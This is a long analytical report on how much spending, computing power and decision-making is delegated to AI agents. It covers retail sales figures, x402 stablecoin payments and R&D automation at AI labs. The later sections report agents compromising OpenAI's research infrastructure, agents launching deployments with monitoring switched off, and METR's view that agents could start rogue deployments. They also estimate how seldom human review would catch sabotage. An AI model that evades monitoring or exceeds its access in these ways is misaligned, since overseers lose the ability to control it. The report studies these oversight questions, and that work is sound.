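Traffic figures count page requests regardless of the money involved. An agent that confirms an $8,000 transfer with one request adds less to them than an agent that opens twenty reviews of an $8 phone charger. A shop could measure delegation more accurately from its own records by matching each signed agent request to the customer's account, the limits the customer had set and the value of any order. These records would cover only agents that identify themselves, and the firms that publish traffic statistics could use them only if shops cooperated.

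## Money that AI agents spend or move

Published figures for money that involves AI agents range from about $5,000 a month to $67 billion in a single week. Most of the gap comes from differences in how involved the AI was in each payment. For the smallest figure, software probably chose what to buy and paid for it. For the largest, a shopper may only have seen a product recommendation before buying in the usual way.

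### One $100 purchase, counted four ways

Suppose someone buys a $100 pair of running shoes online. AI could be involved in at least four ways:

- **Influence:** The shop's own AI recommends the shoes or answers a question about sizes, and the shopper buys them.
- **Referral:** The shopper asks ChatGPT about running shoes, clicks a link in the answer and buys from the shop's site.
- **Confirmed purchase:** An assistant picks the shoes and fills in the order, and the shopper approves it.
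- **Autonomous payment:** The shopper tells an agent to spend up to $120 on running shoes. The agent later chooses a pair and pays without asking again.

Only the autonomous payment is clearly a delegated decision. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agentic commerce, makes the same distinction. It defines an autonomous financial agent as software built on language models that holds money or payment credentials, plans and makes its own transactions, interacts with outside systems and doesn't need a person's approval for each payment. It calls the software a co-pilot if a person has to confirm the payments.

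The same $100 enters some published totals and not others:

| What the AI did | Salesforce's AI-influenced sales | Adobe's AI referrals | Payments made by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the shoes on the shop's site | $100 | Nothing, unless the shopper arrived through an AI link | Nothing |
| Linked to the shop from a chat | Possibly $100 | One visit, with $100 of revenue | Nothing |
| Prepared an order inside the chat for the shopper to confirm | Possibly $100 | Nothing, if the shopper never clicked through to the shop | $100 only if the count includes confirmed purchases |
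| Chose and paid within the $120 limit | Possibly $100 | Nothing, if the shopper never clicked through to the shop | $100 |

If shoppers moved from clicking links to letting agents pay, their purchases could drop out of Adobe's referral count, which could then fall while delegation rose.

### Sales that AI influenced or referred

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers, publishes the largest retail figures. Salesforce (2025) reported that AI and agents influenced 20% of global online orders in Cyber Week 2025, the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and drove $67 billion in sales. It counted influence through product recommendations and customer service conversations. ZDNet Korea's *세일즈포스가 제시한 홀리데이 매출 성장 비결은?* (2026) gives a sales figure of $262 billion for all of November and December 2025. The share of orders influenced by AI appears to have risen since, to 23% in the 2026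 holiday period, according to Sostav's *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей*, which cites Salesforce data.

These are sales to people who saw or used AI at some point but still chose and paid for their purchases themselves. Some of them might have bought the same things without AI. If 90% of the $67 billion in AI-influenced sales during Cyber Week 2025 would have happened anyway, AI added $6.7 billion.

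Salesforce's figures are hard for outsiders to check. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) reports that Salesforce combines its own data with outside data and market assumptions to extrapolate to the whole retail industry. In December 2025, TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little data from other sources to support the claimed effect of AI on e-commerce.

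In a Salesforce survey, only about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to buy something on their behalf, the company's analyst Caila Schwartz said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. She said shoppers used AI more for researching products and finding deals, which suggests that AI influences purchases much more often than it makes them. The 8% is a share of people, so someone who once let an agent buy a phone charger counts the same as someone whose agent does the weekly shop.

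Adobe uses a narrower measure, visits to US retail sites that begin when a shopper clicks a link from an AI service. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that these visits rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026), they brought in 103% more revenue per visit than other traffic, but Adobe didn't disclose their share of total visits or revenue.

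The growth figures can't be converted into dollars without knowing what share of visits came from AI referrals. AI referrals would have produced about 2% of Cyber Monday revenue, or $313 million, if they were 1% of visits, and nearly 10%, or $1.5 billion, if they were 5%. Growth can also look large because it starts from a small base. AI traffic rose 670% on Cyber Monday 2025, but Adobe (2026) still described the number of users as modest in its review of that season.

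Revenue per visit could be higher for AI referrals even if AI doesn't persuade people to spend more. A shopper who has compared six pairs of shoes in a chat arrives ready to buy, while someone who compares them on the shop's site may need several visits. etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) also cites data from Quantum Metric, an analytics company, in which AI-referred visits led to a purchase less often than retail visits overall (3.01% compared with 3.82%) in the five days before Cyber Monday. Quantum Metric has different customers from the company that found higher revenue per visit, and it measured different days, so both results could be right.

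etailment also reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, recorded 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as a year earlier. That is closer to a count of purchases, but it is again a growth rate, and it doesn't separate shoppers who clicked a link from those who let an assistant prepare the order.

### Checkout in a chat and payment by card

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, starting with US sellers on Etsy. ChatGPT showed the product, and the user confirmed the order, delivery and payment details without leaving the chat. In March 2026 OpenAI let merchants use their own checkouts instead and concentrated on helping people find products, saying that the first version of Instant Checkout wasn't as flexible as it wanted.

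That change moved ChatGPT shopping back towards referral. A buyer who would have confirmed the $100 order in the chat now goes to the merchant's checkout, so Adobe's figures may include the purchase again, although the shopper's behaviour has barely changed. Even when Instant Checkout worked as designed, the buyer confirmed each purchase, so its sales were not autonomous payments.

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis from the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, describes four standards for payments by AI agents. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets a user complete a purchase in a conversation. Google's AP2 checks that the user authorised what the agent is buying. MPP, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, lets machines pay other machines for services, and x402 supports similar payments on public blockchains.

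Visa, Mastercard and Stripe also issue tokens that replace a card number when an agent pays. A token can carry limits, such as one merchant and a maximum amount, so a shopper could let an agent buy the running shoes without giving it a card number that works everywhere. Tokens also make it possible to count agent payments, at least for the company that issues them.

Early counts of agent-initiated transactions were tiny. Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of them in controlled trials. Even a thousand at $100 each would total only $100,000.

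A count of tokens would still differ from the amount agents spend. It would miss purchases in which an agent types its user's saved card number into a shop's website, because these look like ordinary online payments to the card network. It would also include purchases that a person confirmed, unless the issuer recorded whether anyone had to approve them. Stein's count of payment tools may instead include many that were never used to pay for anything.

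### Stablecoin payments under x402

x402 payments are much easier for outsiders to study, because they leave a public record. Software asks a server for something, such as a piece of data. The server replies with a price, using the web's long-neglected status code 402, "Payment Required". The software signs a payment and repeats the request. An intermediary called a facilitator then checks the payment, posts it to a blockchain and covers the network fee. Almost all the money is in USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar.

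Earlier attempts at tiny web payments failed partly because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The protocol suits AI agents because they can make that decision thousands of times a day, but it doesn't require an agent. A simple script that pays for the same data every minute leaves the same record as an agent that decided the data was worth buying.

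*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count. It reports 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026. The payments totaled $44.1 million and averaged about 32 cents each.

Even that starting total depends on which payments are counted. Ling and colleagues included only signed payments relayed by facilitators on two published lists. Other services use the same kind of signed payment, and counting all such payments on Base gives $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from the addresses that ever relayed such a payment gives $42.3 billion, nearly 1,000 times the x402 total.

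Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) shows how a looser definition can inflate estimates of agent spending. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted $2.59 billion of x402 payments across five blockchains in August 2026. About 88% went through a single contract that people use to move money between blockchains. Much of the remaining $317 million was also unrelated to agents, including $87.4 million at a trading venue.

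### How the transaction counts get inflated

An operator can generate transactions at almost no cost because the facilitator pays the fees. Suppose an operator owns two wallets and puts $100 in one of them. It sends the money to the other wallet in 10,000 one-cent payments, returns the $100, and repeats the cycle nine more times. The blockchain then shows 100,000 one-cent payments totaling $1,000, although nobody has bought anything and the operator still has its $100.

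Ling and colleagues estimate that the network fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled $355,583, or about a quarter of a cent each. An operator has a reason to create such payments if a high count attracts investors or if activity earns rewards.

Their data include similar cases. In November 2025, three wallets made 27.1 million payments, about a fifth of all payments counted, almost entirely to themselves. All three stopped within the same two seconds. An operator called lnpay put in $10,000 and supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 at a time. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's hub, which sent over 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded the 337 wallets.

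Test payments inflate the number of sellers more than the amount of money. The main x402 catalogue listed 25,163 resources on Base, but these used only 811 distinct payment addresses. Of those, 624 had received at least one payment, which could have been a test, and only 249 had earned $10 or more. Developers also run load tests, which send many payments to check whether a system can handle them.

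Some x402 payments come from real buyers who are speculating on tokens rather than buying a service. Hodge found that much of the x402 volume in late 2025 was consistent with people minting meme tokens, joke cryptocurrencies that buyers hope to resell at a profit. An AI agent could make these payments, but so could a script, and the volume is little evidence of agents buying data or computing power.

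### What remains after filtering

Ling and colleagues grouped wallets that had a common source of funds into clusters and sorted the payments by where the money went. They found that 21.2% of payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a cluster, and the remaining 15.0% went to somebody outside any cluster the researchers could identify.

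Payments within a cluster aren't necessarily fake. A company that manages many customers' wallets would also fund them from one account, and its internal payments could reflect real purchases. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range. At most $20.3 million, or 46% of the value, was not provably fake, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the catalogue.

The true value of independent purchases is probably above the lower figure, since private services don't have to be listed in a public catalogue. The upper figure is generous because it includes all the money circulating within clusters that were not completely closed. Neither figure measures how much AI agents spent, because a person or a script could have made any of these payments.

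Hodge tried to isolate the agents. He started with $52.7 million of x402 payments across Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests to the payers:

- The permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount.
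- The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer had to appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller.

By these tests, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million looked agentic, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge estimates agents' spending in 2026 at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

Even the 7.5% isn't a firm ceiling, because Hodge assumes that an agent will pay varying amounts. He acknowledges that his tests would classify an agent that calls one service at a fixed price as a script. The permissive test could also classify a script that pays varying prices as an agent.

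Other filters also remove much of the reported total. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* reports that a widely quoted figure of $24 million for one 30-day period fell to $3 million when checked against the blockchain. It fell to $1.6 million after an analyst at Artemis Analytics removed suspected wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to create the appearance of activity. The remaining $1.6 million still included payments by ordinary scripts.

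Bitquery's estimate that agents on Base and Polygon moved about $57,000 in August is probably too low by Bitquery's own definition. A single loop of one-cent payments on Polygon moved $57,115. On Base, one wallet made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents to a single address over 52 days, or about $55,000 a month. Both could be automated with no AI involved, so correcting the total doesn't make it a better estimate of what agents buy.

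### Money in wallets that agents control

Payment totals don't measure how much money agents hold, because the same dollars can be counted many times. lnpay's hub received $415,765 from an initial $10,000 that circulated over 40 times.

In principle, balances are easier to measure than payments. Anyone can look up how much an address on a public blockchain holds. But it is hard to find out which addresses belong to AI agents.

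One possible list is ERC-8004, the public registry behind Hodge's strict test, where developers can register agents on several blockchains. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found more than 170,000 registrations by May 13, 2026. But only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one live service, which leaves roughly 12,000.

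Adding up the balances at registered addresses would count some money that agents don't control. Each registration has an address for receiving payments, which is initially the owner's own. If an owner with $50,000 in savings at that address registers an experimental agent and never changes the address, the total would include the $50,000, although the agent may have no way to spend it. The total would also leave out unregistered agents, which could control large balances.

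Agents can also use such wallets for more than buying data. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) lists agents that trade cryptocurrency, manage pools of assets, bet on prediction markets and issue their own coins. A trading agent needs capital, so its wallet may hold far more than that of an agent that buys a few cents' worth of data at a time. None of that capital has to pass through x402.

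The amount an agent can spend can also differ from the balance it holds. On a basic crypto wallet, whoever has the private key can move everything. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that this suits agents badly and recommends spending caps, lists of approved recipients, time limits, human approval above a threshold and a way to revoke access in an emergency. With an enforced cap of $100 a day, a wallet holding $10,000 could lose at most $300 over a three-day weekend, rather than the full balance in one transaction. Estimates of exposure therefore need to account for both the balance and any enforced cap.

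The clearest figures for how much money an agent controls come from individual experiments that disclosed them. For example, the Wall Street Journal's vending agent started with $1,000, and the boutique agent Luna had a budget of $100,000. These amounts show how much two sets of designers were willing to risk, but they can't be used to estimate the total across an economy.

### Automated advertising as a comparison

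Businesses let software spend their money long before language models could. Algorithmic trading is one older example. Online advertising is more like what shopping agents do, because the software buys ad space one small purchase at a time.

Google's Performance Max runs a single campaign across Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other places. Meta's Advantage+ does much the same on Facebook and Instagram. A shoe shop might give either system $100 a day and ask for as many sales as possible. The decisions are divided like this:

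- The shop sets the budget. The software decides how to spread it over the day and among audiences, but it can't raise the overall limit.
- The software usually sets the bid for each chance to show an ad, sometimes within a target from the shop, such as $4 of sales for every $1 of advertising. An auction then determines the price.
- The software chooses where the ad appears and who sees it.

These systems have more autonomy than an automatic reordering service in that they make a new decision at each auction. Every bid counts as a delegated decision because nobody checks it before it takes effect.

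Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that Meta's end-to-end AI advertising tools had passed an annual run rate of $60 billion, or about $5 billion a month. That is more than 450,000 times the top of Hodge's monthly range for agents on x402. At that rate, advertisers spend as much in less than eight hours as the $52.7 million of x402 payments that Hodge started with. Google's accounts divide advertising revenue by where the ads run, so they give no separate figure for Performance Max.

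A looser rule would produce an even larger total. When an advertiser sets its own bids, Meta's software still chooses which users see the ad. If making that choice is enough, most of Meta's 2024 advertising revenue of about $160 billion would count.

It makes more sense to report advertising separately from the total that AI agents spend. The bidding systems can only buy advertising space from Google or Meta, and can't send the advertiser's money to a stranger or sign a contract. But the amount they spend does show that businesses will delegate very large sums when the budget is fixed, the task is narrow and they can measure the results. The few thousand dollars a month spent on x402 is therefore not the most that people are willing to let software spend.

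Advertising also overlaps with retail sales. If the shop's software spends $6 on ads that lead someone to the $100 running shoes, the $6 belongs in the advertising total, and the $100 may appear in Salesforce's total. The figures below can't be added together, because they overlap in this way, cover different periods and use different units.

| Figure | Date | What the AI or other software decided | Who reports it |
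|---|---|---|---|
| $67 billion of online sales "influenced", 20% of orders | Cyber Week 2025 | Which products to recommend, or how to answer a customer | Salesforce |
| 23% of online orders "influenced" | Holiday period 2026 | The same | Salesforce data, in Sostav |
| AI-referred visits to US retail sites up 91% | Cyber Monday 2026 | Which shops and products to link to | Adobe |
| Orders through AI channels 6.6 times the previous year's | Black Friday weekend 2026 | Which products to suggest | Shopify, in etailment |
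| About 8% of shoppers have let an agent buy for them | November 2026 | The purchase, within unknown limits | Salesforce, in KTVU |
| Hundreds of agent-initiated card payments | December 2025 | Varied between controlled trials | Visa |
| $44.1 million of x402 payments on Base, of which $187,861 to $20.3 million may be independent purchases | September 2025 to June 2026 | Unknown, since people and scripts can make the same payments | Ling and colleagues |
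| $154,000 to $1.9 million of x402 payments that look agentic | May 2025 to September 2026 | Probably what to buy and when to pay | Calculated from Hodge |
| $2.59 billion of x402-type payments | August 2026 | Mostly nothing, as people moved money between blockchains | Bitquery |
| $60 billion a year through AI advertising tools | October 2025 | Bids, placement and audience, within a budget set by the advertiser | Meta |

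## Computing power and decisions inside AI companies

Unlike card payments and blockchain transfers, the processor time a company uses internally usually leaves no record outside the company, and most decisions don't either. AI developers are the best-documented exception, because some publish figures on how much of their own research they hand to agents.

AI companies are in a good position to measure the computing power and decisions they delegate to their own agents. When an ordinary firm buys an agent, the supplier has the logs, but only the firm knows what the job was for and who approved it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both kinds of information because their staff use their own agents. They also have a reason to publish it. Both report that AI does a growing share of the work of building new AI, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own successors.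 In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for rules that would make developers publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

These figures, though, come from companies that sell agents. Their researchers are also unusual users, because they have access to unreleased models and run them on a scale that few other employers would pay for.

### Six levels of automation

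Both companies sort research work with a list of over sixty tasks from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. O\*NET itself, the US occupation database, is too coarse. One of its tasks for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

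Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. These ratings appear in later reports as automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
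| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the calls and fits the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

A person still approves the final result of a task at AL4, so that result isn't formally a delegated decision. But many smaller choices made during the task probably are delegated. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model has got worse at arithmetic, the agent picks which tests to run and in what order, and the researcher may see only the diagnosis.

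Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective. The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely someone directs the work, and two people could easily disagree about that.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies this scale to the company's own research. According to the index, the share of work that Claude "leads" (AL4) rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, figures that Pistillo and colleagues also report. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any subset that Anthropic measured. That leaves at least 64% of the work at AL3, where people still make the decisions.

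Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model that tends to overstate how independently it works would raise the whole series, and if the rating model changed between February and August, that alone could produce a rise. People could check for both problems by rating a sample of the same work from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

The threshold could also exaggerate the speed of the change. Suppose a researcher used to give an agent five instructions to clean a dataset, and now gives one and corrects the agent twice. That task might move from AL3 to AL4. If hundreds of tasks were just below the threshold in February, a modest change in each could raise the share from under 1% to 26%. The rise would be real, but it wouldn't mean that AI had taken over a quarter of the research from humans in six months.

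An average can also hide a line of research that AI runs almost by itself. Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each made up of ten equally large tasks, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, with people making the decisions on the rest. Or it might lead all ten tasks in two lines and six in a third. The average is 26% in both cases, but in the second, AI leads two lines from the choice of experiment to the written conclusion, while people only supervise and approve.

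Anthropic's statement that nothing it measured was fully autonomous doesn't rule this out, since every task in those two lines would be at AL4, not AL5. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project that came close, in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. If Anthropic published levels for each line of research, outsiders could see how common such projects are.

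### Code and agent workdays

In June Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code going into its production codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. By November the figure for merged code was over 90%. The title of The Decoder's article *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the higher figure for June, but that was an estimate by the company's leaders that included scripts and experimental code.

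Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model raised their output fourfold, and the company thought the true figure was a bit lower.

The share of code written by Claude can rise from 5% to 90% without Claude taking over any decisions. A team leader who used to choose ten experiments a week and have engineers write the code may now choose the same ten and have Claude write it. If she later lets Claude choose the experiments too, the share stays at 90%, even though she has delegated the most important decision in the process.

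Counts of agents have a similar weakness, because they may include agents that are waiting for a person. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August, but the company has said that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If 80% of the 30,000 agents were waiting, about 6,000 were working at any given moment.

OpenAI instead counts running time, which avoids that problem. Its unit is the agent workday, which is eight hours of continuous work by an agent (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

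By November the published figure was 5.7, but accounts differ on the unit. Pistillo and colleagues report 5.7 agent workdays per human workday. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days a week, the comparable figure is about 8.0 per human workday (5.7 × 7 / 5), and agent use has grown 2.6-fold since August rather than 1.8-fold.

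Either way, the ratio is less dramatic than it sounds. On Infobae's reading, 5.7 agent workdays are 45.6 hours of running time, which two agents could complete in a day by running nearly round the clock. A researcher who delegates only the job of noticing when a training run breaks, and leaves an agent watching it from six in the evening until ten the next morning, adds two agent workdays.

### Who sets the direction and who approves

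Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between work, setting direction and approval. For example, when a team tests whether a new filter for training data improves a model, writing the filter and running the test is work. Choosing to study filters is setting direction, and committing the filter to the next expensive training run is approval. They conclude that work has moved to agents the most and decisions the least.

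OpenAI also said in September that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output tokens. That small share is weak evidence that people make most of the decisions, because agents could make many of them using very few tokens. A decision to drop a project might take one paragraph, while the code for a project runs to thousands of lines.

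The November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, gives more direct evidence of what agents can do alone. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models might not explain all of the improvement.

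Success also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. An agent that fails at about two-thirds of launches needs human supervision, even if it has permission to act alone.

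OpenAI also asked where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had supplied key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea for both models.

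These recollections probably understate the agents' role, as participants' own accounts did in the trial with farm data. An OpenAI researcher who has discussed an idea with Codex for a week may have trouble remembering which of them came up with it.

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a poor detour and asked its models for the next step. Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 six months earlier. This suggests that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers overall, because the test included only cases where the researcher had gone wrong. A fair comparison would also include cases where the researcher was right.

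People such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committee members still approve the biggest steps. OpenAI used that authority on July 20 to temporarily shut down the service it used for training when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering a rule that would reserve certain decisions for people but hasn't said which ones.

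Authority to switch agents off is less useful if a company would lose a lot by using it. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Nobody actually had to give anything up, so the exact numbers aren't very informative, but people who value agents that highly would probably resist losing them for long.

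### How much of the agents' activity people review

Automated monitors, which are themselves AI systems, read transcripts of what Anthropic's agents do and flag those that look harmful. Pistillo and colleagues used the company's figures to estimate how many transcripts people read:

- The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week.
- That is one to two in every thousand, so there are about 50 million (100,000 / 0.002) to 100 million (100,000 / 0.001) transcripts a week.
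- People review about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million.

As a percentage, that is 0.00005% to 0.0001%, and it covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures from March imply that 0.001% to 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions went to human review. That rate is 10 to 200 times higher, though the two companies may count agents' activity in units of different sizes.

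These figures cover only dedicated safety reviews. They exclude engineers' reading of their agents' code before merging it, and people at Anthropic still did so much of this in June that it had become the new bottleneck. So the figures don't mean that nobody looks at 99.9999% of what agents produce.

Safety review depends heavily on the monitors. If 100 of 75 million transcripts in a week contained serious sabotage, reviewers who picked 50 transcripts at random would find a case about once every 15,000 weeks. If the monitors flagged 90 of the 100, and reviewers picked 50 of the 100,000 flags at random, they would find one about every 22 weeks.

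Anthropic uses more automated filtering and AI-written summaries to choose which flags a person sees. This step has to reduce 2,000 flags to one, so it matters at least as much as the original flagging. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising or the human review.

When a monitor clears a transcript, the decision not to show it to a person takes effect without anyone reviewing it. This fits the definition of a delegated decision, and Anthropic delegates at least 50 million of these a week, almost all of them surely trivial.

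### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders have checked some of what Anthropic says. METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, studied the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

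The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computation used to train models, wasn't the cause. It attributed, with a lot of uncertainty, about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. If the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that help.

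The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate overall improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it was.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part. This is the most useful finding for measuring delegation, because it suggests that a company can double its pace of research while its researchers keep most of the important decisions. However, METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

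In informal Slack polls, some employees estimated that the latest model made them as much as 12 times faster. METR called this very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, finding that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

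Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's statement that it submitted a full report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, but couldn't overrule them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that withholding details makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but it means the strongest evidence about AI research is the least likely to become public. METR's comparison of public and private documents shows that the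 difference between them can matter. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

METR planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues note that this check was dropped partway through the assessment. The published work therefore does not independently confirm how the company divides its computing power between making models safer and making them more capable.

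Later checks may be easier because in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish said this arrangement is separate from the November assessment.

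### Computing power used and computing power controlled

Agents use processors to run their own language models and to carry out the experiments and training runs they start. Token totals are a rough guide to how much processing the language models use, but they don't include the experiments and training runs.

The number of tokens an agent generates can be a poor measure of how much computing power it controls. One agent might generate millions of tokens summarising the logs of old experiments without being able to start a new one. Another might write a 50-token command that runs a job on 1,000 processors for a day, using 24,000 processor-hours.

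Most published figures measure token use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the company's research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's daily use rose from over $600 in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it reached $23,000. These list prices don't show what the tokens cost OpenAI to produce, and the agents could not spend any of that money themselves.

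OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. The token count doesn't show whether people assigned every part of the problem or the agents divided it among themselves.

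The amount of computing power agents may allocate at their own discretion would be a better measure of control. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies disclose it, but they cite no figure from any company. OpenAI's 35% success rate at launching training runs shows that its researchers ask agents to start them, but not who chose the size of the run or whether the agent could have started a larger one.

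Even a published quota might underestimate how much computing power agents could use. OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. METR concluded earlier in 2026 that agents inside AI companies plausibly had "the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", in which copies of an agent run without the company's knowledge or permission.

Processors also move quickly between uses when restrictions change. On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the processor allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that other models started with nearly three times the allocation of Astra-class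 models, and that the total fell by about 2%.

OpenAI says researchers reported finding other uses for the processors, so people seem to have made those choices. The allocation figures alone couldn't show who made the choices, because they record only which models the processors went to.

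## Forecasts for 2028 and beyond

In a widely repeated forecast from October 2024, Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, predicted that "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions" would be "made autonomously through agentic AI" by 2028, up from 0% in 2024 (Gartner, 2024). Gartner uses "agentic AI" to mean systems that plan and act on their own to reach a user's goal, which is roughly what AI agents do.

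If Gartner's forecast comes true, about one in seven routine decisions at work will take effect without a person judging them first. But Gartner hasn't said publicly what it would count, and whether the forecast proves correct could depend on that.

### Where the 15% came from

Gartner presented the 15% forecast in a list of ten technology trends at a conference in Florida. The announcement gives no method, data source or denominator. Seven months earlier, Gartner (2024) had predicted that a third of interactions with generative AI services would use autonomous agents or similar models by 2028. That prediction can't explain the 15%, because it is a share of interactions with AI, not of decisions made at work.

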